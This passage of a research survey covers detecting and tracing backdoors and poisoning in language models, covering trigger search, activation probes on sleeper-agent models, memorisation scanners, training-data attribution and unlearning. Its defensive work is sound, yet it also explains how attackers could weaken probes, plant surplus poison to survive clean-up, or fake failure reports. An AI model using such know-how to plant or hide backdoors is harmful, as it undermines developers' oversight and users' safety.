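Several proposed defences against subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait is being transferred. Inoculation prompting, for example, adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples so that the student does not adopt the trait more generally. Egan and colleagues instead try to discover an unknown trait, using several datasets from the same teacher. They assume that the trait affects training on each dataset in much the same way, while the useful skills differ between datasets.

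They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each of m datasets. If θ₀ is the base model's parameters and θⱼ the parameters after training on dataset j, the change is Δⱼ = θⱼ − θ₀. Let Δ̄ be the average change and S the covariance matrix, which records how much the changes vary in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is

u ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the change varies between datasets, leaving mainly the change they have in common. The inconsistency of a direction is the variance of the change along it divided by the square of the average change. Under the method's assumptions, the squared share of u that points away from the trait is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skills' inconsistency, plus a small error. If the trait's inconsistency is a tenth of the skills', the bound is about 1%.

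Egan and colleagues tested the method on preferences for animals, using ten tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. When they removed a suitable amount, the preference disappeared and performance did not drop on the tasks they measured. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could reveal an unknown trait to a developer.

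The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to work out whether it represents a harmful trait or an ordinary skill. Egan and colleagues have not tested it on backdoors, which may be harder to find because the trait appears only under certain conditions. They also knew that each dataset came from a single teacher with the same trait. A web crawl is not divided by author, and even if it were, the method would not identify individual poisoned documents. The method is better suited to checking a supplier of synthetic data, who can provide several datasets from one model.

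## Experiments on finding a backdoor in a trained model

If poison gets past the filters, a developer can still test the finished model. Ordinary evaluation won't reveal a backdoor unless the test prompts contain the trigger. Adding random strings to the prompts would hardly help, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens.

Researchers have instead searched for inputs that force a suspicious output, examined models' internal activations, and prompted models to reproduce poison they had memorised. The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable don't rule out these methods, since they concern backdoors that the trainer plants directly. But the published results depend heavily on what the testers knew in advance, and a developer checking its own model usually knows much less.

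### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class that the model can output. Let c be the class, t(x) the image x with a candidate trigger added, and M the model. If L measures how far the model's answer is from c, the search looks for

t̂ = argmin over t of the average of L( M(t(x)), c ) over clean images x

To check an image classifier for a backdoor, a tester can search for the smallest pattern that, when added to images, makes the model predict a given class. A large enough pattern can do this for almost any class, so the tester suspects a class that needs an unusually small one. The test requires the model and some clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger or the target class. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) applies the same objective to text.

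Detectors can flag clean models as backdoored. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2020, found that models learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these shortcuts "natural trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* and name them as a persistent source of false alarms.

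Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps. One TrojAI team got around this by searching over weighted mixtures of all the tokens in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the mixture towards a single token. A related method, PICCOLO, looks for likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. Across 3,839 language classifiers, about half poisoned, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

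A chat model also has no short list of possible outputs to try. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) starts from a suspected response, ranks single tokens by how strongly they produce it, then keeps the best few and extends them one token at a time. It excludes words naturally associated with the response, since these would score well even in a clean model. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) has the model generate its own trigger, but the prompt states what kind of misbehaviour the trigger might cause.

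Longer triggers are harder to recover. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), two search methods always found a one-token trigger in models of 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. For a three-token trigger, the better method's recovery rate was 80–100%, depending on the model and dataset, and the other's was 23–63%. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar gap between methods on classification tasks.

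### A competition with five poisoned chat models

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to find triggers that switch off a chat model's safety training. The organisers poisoned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different trigger, by altering 25% of the data for reinforcement learning from human preferences. For each model, entrants had to find a string t that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question q:

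min over t of Σ r( q, M(q + t) )

A reward model scored the answers, giving high values to safe ones. The average scores for the five models summed to 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4, 91% of the way from the first total to the second. The next two scored −29.7 and −20.4, and five entries got less than a quarter of the way.

Entrants had a lot of help. They knew that every model had a backdoor, what the backdoor did and where the trigger went. They also knew that their answer had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. A month before the deadline, the organisers added that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Entrants also had the reward model, which the organisers had trained on clean data.

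Having five models to compare probably helped the teams most. The two best teams reasoned that training on a trigger would move the vectors representing its tokens, so they looked for tokens whose vectors differed most between models. For four of the models, the winning team reduced the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Even 62 tokens allow only about 900 million five-token sequences, few enough for a random search to make progress. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character.

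Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several such models. A developer worried about its preference data could compare the model before and after training on that data, although training on clean data also moves the vectors. For poison in the pretraining corpus, the developer would need a second model pretrained without the poison.

The contest also didn't test whether anyone could tell a poisoned model from a clean one, because all five models were poisoned. For one model, the winning team found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A clean model might also have strings that get around its safety training, so finding one doesn't prove that somebody poisoned the model.

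### TrojAI's tests on language models

TrojAI tested whether detectors could tell poisoned models from clean ones. In each round, teams developed detectors on sample models and submitted them for testing on hidden models of both kinds. Some detectors looked for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. These were fast, but worked best on small models and with reference models for comparison. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

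BAIT, the winning method in the language-model rounds, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model continues with the same high-probability sequence after many different prompts. It had a perfect AUC in two versions of a TrojAI round. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the sentence, but the method assumes that the planted output is a fixed sentence.

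Perfect scores were also easier to get because the organisers had selected strong backdoors. One language-model round included only poisoned models in which every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%, and four teams had a perfect AUC on these models. The same detectors' results varied widely on a test set that included 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors reduced the median AUC by less than 0.05. Still, weak backdoors are a realistic concern, since the rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents seldom worked after post-training.

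Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The rounds used fixed phrases as triggers, but an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also warn that detectors easily overfit to the sample models and are sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in poisoning.

### Reading internal activations

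A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Let h(x) be the activations at the last token of prompt x. The tester averages h over two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, and uses the difference as a direction:

u = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

score(x) = h(x) · u

In 2024, MacDiarmid and others tried to find backdoors in models from the *Sleeper Agents* research. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their probes detected the backdoor behaviour even when the prompts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes separated triggered prompts from others with an AUC above 0.99.

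The probe responds only when the trigger is present, so a developer who doesn't have the trigger can't use it to rule out a backdoor before release. It could be more useful as a monitor after release, when the attacker supplies the trigger. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may be absent in other model families or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

Reese and colleagues tested probes on backdoors in 40 language models, but built the probes from prompts that contained the known triggers. The mean AUC was 0.935 when they used the best layer for each backdoor. AUC depended mainly on how the poisoner had arranged the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. An attacker could therefore make probing less reliable without knowing anything about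 the probe.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, have given mixed results. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, though the researchers knew the triggers. TrojAI's evaluators could not confirm that their autoencoders had learned a feature for the trigger.

Finding an unknown trigger from activations is harder, particularly if the trigger is a situation rather than a fixed string. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post, reports success on toy backdoors and failure in more realistic settings. For one poisoned Llama 2 model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases related to the trigger first, but none of them activated the backdoor. A person would still have to work out the trigger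 from those phrases.

### Getting the model to reproduce its poison

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include the poison. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses this memorisation and needs neither a clean reference model nor a list of suspected triggers.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The poisoned models often responded with complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. Software then collects fragments that recur in the output and scores each candidate t:

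score(t) = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much the model attends to the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the output is predictable. D is a scaled average of the log-probabilities of the model's usual answer, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low total suggests that the candidate is a trigger, because the model tended to process triggers separately from the rest of the prompt, and triggers tended to make the output predictable and the usual answer less likely. The scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

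Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, the scanner ranked part of the planted output above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments it had collected.

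The table shows the share of fixed-sentence models that each of three methods detected. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. ICLScan, which flags models in which a new backdoor is easy to create through the prompt, was given the planted sentence.

| Model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | – | 67% |
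| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison with BAIT is approximate because BAIT's percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so they may include an extra model in each group. The advantage over BAIT on the two larger models is small enough that an extra model could affect the comparison.

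The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. But a false alarm would be less of a problem here than in a search of the corpus, because the developer can try the proposed trigger and see what the model does.

The scanner also needs some prior knowledge of the planted behaviour. Its search doesn't use this knowledge, but its final test does. If the planted behaviour is a fixed sentence, the test measures whether answers to different questions become alike. If it is insecure code, the test runs a program that looks for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different score weights for the two tasks. A developer who didn't know what to look for would need a separate test for every kind of misbehaviour they could think of.

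The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. Responses to inexact triggers make detection easier, but an attacker could train the model to ignore them. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this and say they focused on fixed triggers and did not study ones that vary with context.

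### Backdoors planted before post-training

Rando et al., Bullwinkel et al. and the organisers of TrojAI's language-model round, "llm-pretrain", all planted their backdoors after pretraining, despite the round's name. Their results therefore don't show whether a detector would work on a model that an attacker poisoned during pretraining and the developer then post-trained on clean data.

There are reasons to expect the memorisation method to do worse on such a model. In the fixed-sentence models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves, half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the final fine-tuning stage were poison, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were spread through 260 billion tokens. The scanner's opening prompt also matches the text that came just before the poison in fine-tuning. Poison on a web page would not normally follow a chat marker, so after post-training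 the same prompt might mostly make the model output clean conversations.

BAIT might be less affected because it depends on the planted output, not on how the poison was formatted. It would still work only if the backdoor remained strong and its output stayed fixed. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents would be a good test, and testers could measure false alarms on the clean agents.

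## Experiments on tracing a behaviour to its training data

Once a scanner has recovered a trigger or a user has reported a bad answer, the developer has an example of the misbehaviour, which a corpus filter lacks. Training data attribution starts from that example and estimates which training data made the misbehaviour more likely. The best methods have found nearly all the poison in fine-tuning sets of a few thousand examples, but there appears to be no published test on known poison in a web-scale corpus.

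### What an attribution score measures

Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of a model with parameters θ, such as the log-probability of the planted output after a prompt with the trigger. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is the change in f when the developer trains without it. If T is the training set,

effect(z) = f( θ(T) ) − f( θ(T without z) )

Measuring the effect of each of 5,000 training examples by retraining the model without it takes 5,000 extra training runs, and more if the investigator averages out the random differences between runs. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the effect from a model that has already been trained.

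Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Suppose the developer gives z a little extra weight ε. With N training examples and a loss L, training then finds

θ(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) ]

At the minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

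H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule to f gives

influence(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Deleting z means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is influence(z)/N. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that H has an inverse and that the change is small. Developers usually stop training large networks before they reach a minimum, and H often has no inverse unless the investigator adds a small constant to its diagonal.

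TracIn, which Pruthi and others introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead. One training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), which changes f by about −η ∇f(θ) · ∇L(z, θ). TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints c:

TracIn(z) = −Σ_c η_c ∇f(θ_c) · ∇L(z, θ_c)

This avoids the inverse Hessian, but it ignores what later training steps do to the change that z made.

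These quantities can disagree even without any approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough for accurate calculation and ranked its training examples in two ways, by the effect of a single training step and by the influence-function response. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two methods that identify different examples may therefore both be accurate, because they measure different effects. The relevant effect for investigating poison is what happens when the developer removes the examples and retrains.

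### What the approximations change and cost

The full Hessian is too large to compute for a language model, so EK-FAC approximates it one layer at a time and ignores interactions between layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it approximates a block of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries using two matrices with 34 million entries in total. One matrix describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs. Grosse and others used EK-FAC in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

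The investigator still needs a gradient for every candidate document. Computing one takes about as much computation as training on the document once, so scoring a whole pretraining corpus takes roughly as much as the pretraining run, and TracIn multiplies this by the number of checkpoints. Storage is also a problem, since the gradients of a 13-billion-parameter model for 260 million documents would fill 6.8 exabytes at two bytes per parameter.

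TRAK, a 2023 method by Park and others, compresses each gradient with a random projection. Reducing each gradient to 8,192 numbers cuts the storage needed for the same 260 million documents to about 4.3 terabytes. TRAK also treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters, which simplifies the rest of the calculation. Averaging over several trained models improves the estimates, but developers of large language models seldom have several.

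Ilyas and Engstrom instead made the calculation more exact in *MAGIC* (2025). They differentiate through the entire training run, including its particular data order, to calculate how each example's weight affected the final model. They report that the predictions closely match the results of retraining without small random parts of the data. But the investigator has to work back through the whole run separately for each behaviour. That may be practical after a serious incident with a fine-tuned model, but hardly for pretraining.

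### Poison Forensics

*Poison Forensics* (Shan and others, 2022) describes a method that starts from one observed failure, an input that a classifier mislabelled. It then works by elimination instead of judging examples one at a time.

The investigator describes each training example by how it pushes the model's parameters and sorts the examples into two clusters. Poisoned examples serve the same purpose, so they should push in similar directions and end up together. The investigator then makes the model approximately forget one cluster, C, without retraining from scratch, and applies this test:

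if L( (x, y), θ without C ) ≤ L( (x, y), θ ), clear C of suspicion

A low loss on (x, y) means the model makes the error confidently. If C contains only clean data, removing it increases the poison's share of the remainder, so the model should still make the error, perhaps more confidently. If C contains the poison, removing it should weaken the error. After clearing a cluster, the investigator sorts the remaining suspects again and continues until the test clears no more of them.

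Shan and others report precision of at least 98% and recall of at least 96% on image and malware classifiers. Applying the method to a web-scale corpus would be much harder. If each round cleared half the suspects, narrowing 200 million documents to 250 would take about 20 rounds, and in the first round the model would have to forget 100 million documents.

Two groups have since used versions of Poison Forensics as a baseline for language models. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned examples in code completion. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it missed 0% to 63% in systems that look up documents before answering. Zhang's group used a language model for the clustering, so their result is weak evidence about the original method. Gao's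 group assume that developers have not kept gradients from training, although a developer with the model and the data could compute new ones.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare what happens inside the model when it processes each example. Their method, RepT, uses two vectors from one layer. The first, a, is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The second, g, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation for the first token of the response, which indicates how the activation would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two and measures the angle between the result for a training example and the result for the failure:

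score(z) = cos( [a(z), g(z)], [a(failure), g(failure)] )

In the backdoor test, 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, more than 99% of RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. For the seven gradient-based methods compared with RepT, the figure was between 4% and 8%. Random selection would give 5%.

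Li and colleagues attribute part of this failure to response length, because short responses produce larger gradients regardless of their content. The gradient methods did better at tracing false facts. When 100 of 1,000 examples were false, between 60% and 98% of the influence function's ten highest-ranked examples were false, though its accuracy fell sharply further down the list.

RepT's near-perfect score comes from a favourable test. All the poisoned examples had the same trigger and the same kind of altered response, so the examples that resembled the failure were almost exactly the ones that had helped to cause it. The 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which shares three authors with the RepT paper, made it easier to tell resemblance from causation. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger appeared in one kind of context with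 a wrong answer. In another 500, the same kind of trigger appeared in a different context with the right answer, so a method that only looked for the trigger would flag harmless examples too.

The table shows how well three gradient methods ranked the poison with each measure of behaviour as f. A score of 1 means all the poisoned examples came first, and a random ranking scored 0.105.

| Measure of behaviour | TracIn | TRAK | LESS |
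|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over the whole response | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| Model's score for the wrong answer | 0.872 | 0.193 | 0.183 |
| Its lead over the best other answer | 0.782 | 0.184 | 0.207 |

The poison changed only the final answer, a tiny part of the response, so averaging over every token diluted the signal. TracIn probably did best because it uses checkpoints from throughout training. By the end, a model has learned the poisoned examples well, so they produce small gradients.

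Li and colleagues then deleted the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by the wrong answer's score, and retrained. The attack success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they deleted exactly the 500 poisoned examples. About 84% of the examples TracIn selected were poisoned, so roughly 80 poisoned examples remained in the training data, but they did not keep the backdoor working. Deleting the examples that TRAK and LESS ranked highest barely weakened the attack.

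This is the best evidence that attribution can identify a backdoor's cause in fine-tuning data, but the result varied between models. With the same measure, TracIn scored 0.855 on Gemma 2 and only 0.464 on Llama 3.1, which had learned the backdoor less well. The investigator also has to start from an example of the planted behaviour. When the researchers changed the test prompt or target answer so that it no longer matched, no version scored above 0.31.

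Gao and colleagues' method for code completion, CodeTracer, traces poison without estimating influence. It starts from a user's report of an insecure suggestion. A language model describes what is unsafe about the code, a similarity search selects 500 training files, and the language model checks each file for the same flaw. The researchers tested 24 combinations of attack and security flaw, with 20 poisoned files (140 for one attack) among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in each combination. After the researchers removed the flagged files, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

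Gao and colleagues describe CodeTracer's false-positive rate as close to zero. In one case, it flagged 40 clean files along with about 20 poisoned ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. A developer can delete 40 files out of 80,000 without noticing the loss, but the errors would matter to anyone who used the list to accuse contributors. CodeTracer also relies on poisoned files containing the flaw they teach the model. It would have little to search for if the poison's effect weren't visible in the files, as in subliminal learning.

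### Why retrieval systems are easier

If an assistant looks up documents before it answers, the possible sources of an error are the few texts it received with the question. RAGForensics, a method tested by Zhang and colleagues, takes the five texts that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one steers the answer towards the reported error. It sets aside those that do, retrieves replacements and repeats until it has five texts that the model judges harmless. Across three attacks and three datasets, it missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones.

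The size of the database hardly matters, because a text the system did not retrieve cannot have influenced the answer. The counterfactual test also takes little compute, because it needs no retraining. Zhang and colleagues remove the suspected texts and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong in the same way, they conclude that the error came from the model and not from an attack on the database.

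### When no single document matters

Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. Let g(k) be 1 if k documents are enough to plant the backdoor and 0 if they are not, and suppose the threshold is 180. For a model trained on 250 of them,

g(250) − g(249) = 0

Each of the 250 poisoned documents has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so their effects add up to zero, although deleting all the documents together would remove the backdoor. Nothing would change until the investigator had deleted at least 71 of them. Influence functions have the same weakness, because they predict the effect of deleting a group by adding up the effects of its members.

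A continuous measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of the planted output, can help because it may keep rising slightly with each extra document even after the attack always works. Those small differences may be enough to rank poison above clean text. TracIn's early checkpoints can also help, because the model had not yet fully learned the backdoor and each document still made a difference. But scores that rank documents well can still be inaccurate, and their sum may greatly understate the combined effect of the poisoned documents.

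The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages an example's effect over training sets of every size and composition. In the example above, each poisoned document would receive 1/250 of the credit, because each is equally likely to be the one that brings the total to the threshold. Estimating these values requires training on many subsets, which is infeasible for a large model.

Deleting random groups of documents would do little to locate the poison. Suppose an investigator has 5,000 suspect documents, including all 250 poisoned ones, and divides them at random into ten groups. Each group contains about 25 poisoned documents, so deleting any one group leaves about 225, and the backdoor survives each deletion. The investigator first has to concentrate the poison in one group by ranking or clustering the documents. Poison Forensics also depends on this concentration. If its clustering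 split the poison into two halves, each enough to sustain the error, its test might wrongly clear both.

The threshold also determines how much poison a tracing method has to find. If the attacker planted p documents and the threshold is k*, deleting a share R of them removes the backdoor only if

R > 1 − k*/p

If a backdoor needs at least 180 poisoned documents to work, the investigator must find more than 28% of them if the attacker planted 250, 64% if the attacker planted 500, or 96% if the attacker planted 5,000. An attacker can therefore protect a backdoor against a partial clean-up by planting far more documents than it needs.

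### Whether influence scores predict the effect of changing the data

The deletion results for TracIn are encouraging, but tests on behaviours that nobody planted have gone worse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models with 1 to 7 billion parameters admit that a question has no known answer. The researchers used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted each group or doubled its weight, and retrained on the data in the same order.

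The effects were weak and inconsistent across four models, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Changing the size of the weights did not help. In one result from a similar test on refusing harmful requests, deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the HarmBench safety score from the unmodified model's 0.841 to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work by Li and others and by Lee and others, in which examples chosen by influence had little advantage over random ones.

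Luo and colleagues reply that the influence function had identified relevant examples, but that deleting them was the wrong way to use them. When they kept the questions but rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage the behaviour, the model's behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction. In the HarmBench test, rewriting the selected answers to encourage compliance reduced the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples.

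This is good evidence that editing the selected examples is an effective way to change the behaviour, but it does not show that their original answers caused it. Rewriting 2.5% of a fine-tuning set is itself close to a poisoning attack, whereas an investigator needs to know what effect the original text had.

Bae and others defended influence functions on different grounds in 2022. They found that in neural networks the scores are fairly accurate estimates of how the trained model would change if the developer adjusted it for one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. This is why the scores often fail to match the results of leave-one-out retraining. Such estimates may be enough to find mislabelled data, but they don't show what a new training run would produce.

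Luo and colleagues probably failed where Li and colleagues succeeded in removing a backdoor largely because the behaviours were different. Thousands of ordinary examples can teach a model when to refuse or admit ignorance, so the remaining examples can make up for the deleted 2.5%. Only the poison taught the backdoor, and Li and colleagues deleted most of it. If this explanation is right, attribution should work better on a specific command after a trigger than on a general bias, which ordinary text also influences. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly.

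### From 5,000 examples to hundreds of millions

In the RepT experiment, 250 of the 5,000 examples (one in 20) were poisoned. Of the 4,750 clean examples, an average of about 0.5 appeared in RepT's top 250, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.01%. If a corpus of 200 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones (one in 800,000), the same rate would mean flagging about 21,000 clean documents along with them, and precision would fall from above 99% to about 1%.

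Even so, a person spending five minutes on each document could read all 21,000 in about a year of full-time work. After a serious incident, a large developer might well consider that worthwhile, or might delete them all instead. The false-positive rate is the doubtful part of the estimate, because a web crawl contains far more text that happens to resemble the failure than a few thousand clean instructions do.

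The methods also don't transfer directly to pretraining. RepT compares the end of a prompt with the start of a response, but an ordinary web page has no prompt or response. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers examined the model soon after it had learned the poison, and the poison had the same format as the failure. A document from early in pretraining may be followed by trillions of tokens of other text and then by post-training, and the behaviour may appear in a conversation or command that looks nothing like the document.

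Attribution is computationally feasible on a large pretraining corpus. Chang and others (2025) applied a gradient method, TrackStar, to an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens without narrowing down the candidates first. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model's answer. They traced facts, however, and did not test TrackStar on planted poison.

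Researchers have tested removal and retraining only on much smaller pretraining runs. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train two copies of the finished model on one of its own outputs, making the output more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. They then identify the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies as the output's likely sources. Each copy must process the corpus once, and the two passes together take about two-thirds of the computation of training on it.

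For four generated texts, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and trained a new model from scratch each time. These models predicted the texts less well than models trained without passages chosen by three other methods. But the experiment used a small model based on GPT-2 and a corpus of only 2 million tokens of literature. A developer of a current model could not repeat the test for each suspicion, because each test would require another pretraining run.

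A test that needs less compute would be to continue training an earlier checkpoint with and without the suspected documents. This would show whether the documents can teach the behaviour, but it wouldn't prove that they did so in the original run, because other documents might have been enough on their own.

### From a document to an author and a motive

An attribution score estimates a document's effect on a model. Identifying who wrote the document takes other evidence, such as account records, a site's edit history or the date when a crawler first captured the text. This evidence can point to the wrong person if the attacker used a stolen account or posted on someone else's site. If several sites carried the same text, deduplication may have removed the original and kept a copy, so the investigation would lead to whoever republished it.

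Tracing a behaviour to a contributor is easier when the developer records who supplied each piece of data. A company that buys fine-tuning data can keep the supplier's name with each example. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in updates, researchers have traced poisoned updates to the participants who sent them. These methods usually require the operator to store the updates. The open web has no comparable record of who contributed what.

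Proving intent is harder still. A document that pairs a meaningless string with a dangerous command has few innocent explanations, and so does a large set of such documents posted by new accounts in the same week. A false claim about a medicine could be an honest mistake, even if it had a large effect on the model. Conversely, a document may have had no measurable effect because the attacker planted more documents than necessary, but its author would be just as responsible.

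Attackers could also exploit the investigation by inventing a failure report to get innocent data flagged. Gao and colleagues assume that users report failures honestly, but they acknowledge this risk and suggest having a person review reports first.

An investigator's choice of method can also affect the result. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Methods using different kinds of information generally agreed little on how to rank the training data, and the rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Naming the method and the measure of behaviour before examining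 the results would reduce that risk, and testing the claim by retraining the model without the suspect data would reduce it further.

### What a developer could do with the answer

If tracing succeeded, the surest remedy would be to delete the poison and retrain. This is practical for a fine-tuned model but extremely expensive for a pretrained one. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this expense by changing the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. A common method is to train the model to predict those examples badly, then train it on the remaining data to restore its performance there.

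In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and others tested whether several unlearning methods could remove the effects of poisoned training data. They gave the methods the exact set of poisoned examples, which an investigator would not normally have. The methods still failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Some of these methods had seemed successful in earlier tests of whether an outsider could tell that a model had trained on the deleted data. Pawelczyk and others suggest that poison moves a model's parameters further than the same amount of clean data does, and in directions that training on clean data does little to reverse.

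Removing poison is harder when tracing has found only part of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and others gave unlearning methods only part of the manipulated data. Most methods worked only when most of that data had been identified, and so did retraining from scratch without the identified examples, which is consistent with the threshold argument. One method, which weakens the parameters most important to the identified examples, had some success when only a small portion had been identified. Schoepf and others improved on it in *Potion* (2024), where unlearning from a partial list removed more of the poison's effect than retraining without the listed examples. This is possible because a retrained model learns the backdoor again from the undetected poison, while unlearning can disable the mechanism that all the poisoned examples share. Their experiments used image classifiers,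 so the result may not hold for language models.

A partial list of poisoned documents can still help if unlearning fails. The documents may reveal the trigger and the planted behaviour. The developer can then train the model against that behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with their language-switching backdoor. The developer can also search the corpus for related documents and remove them before training the next model.

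## Measurements of how planted text reaches training sets

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outside attacker first has to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could do this with image datasets and Wikipedia, and Graf and colleagues studied comments on ordinary web pages. For ethical reasons, neither group planted anything on the live web, so they estimated the chance of success from real pages, edit histories and download logs.

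### Image datasets that change after publication

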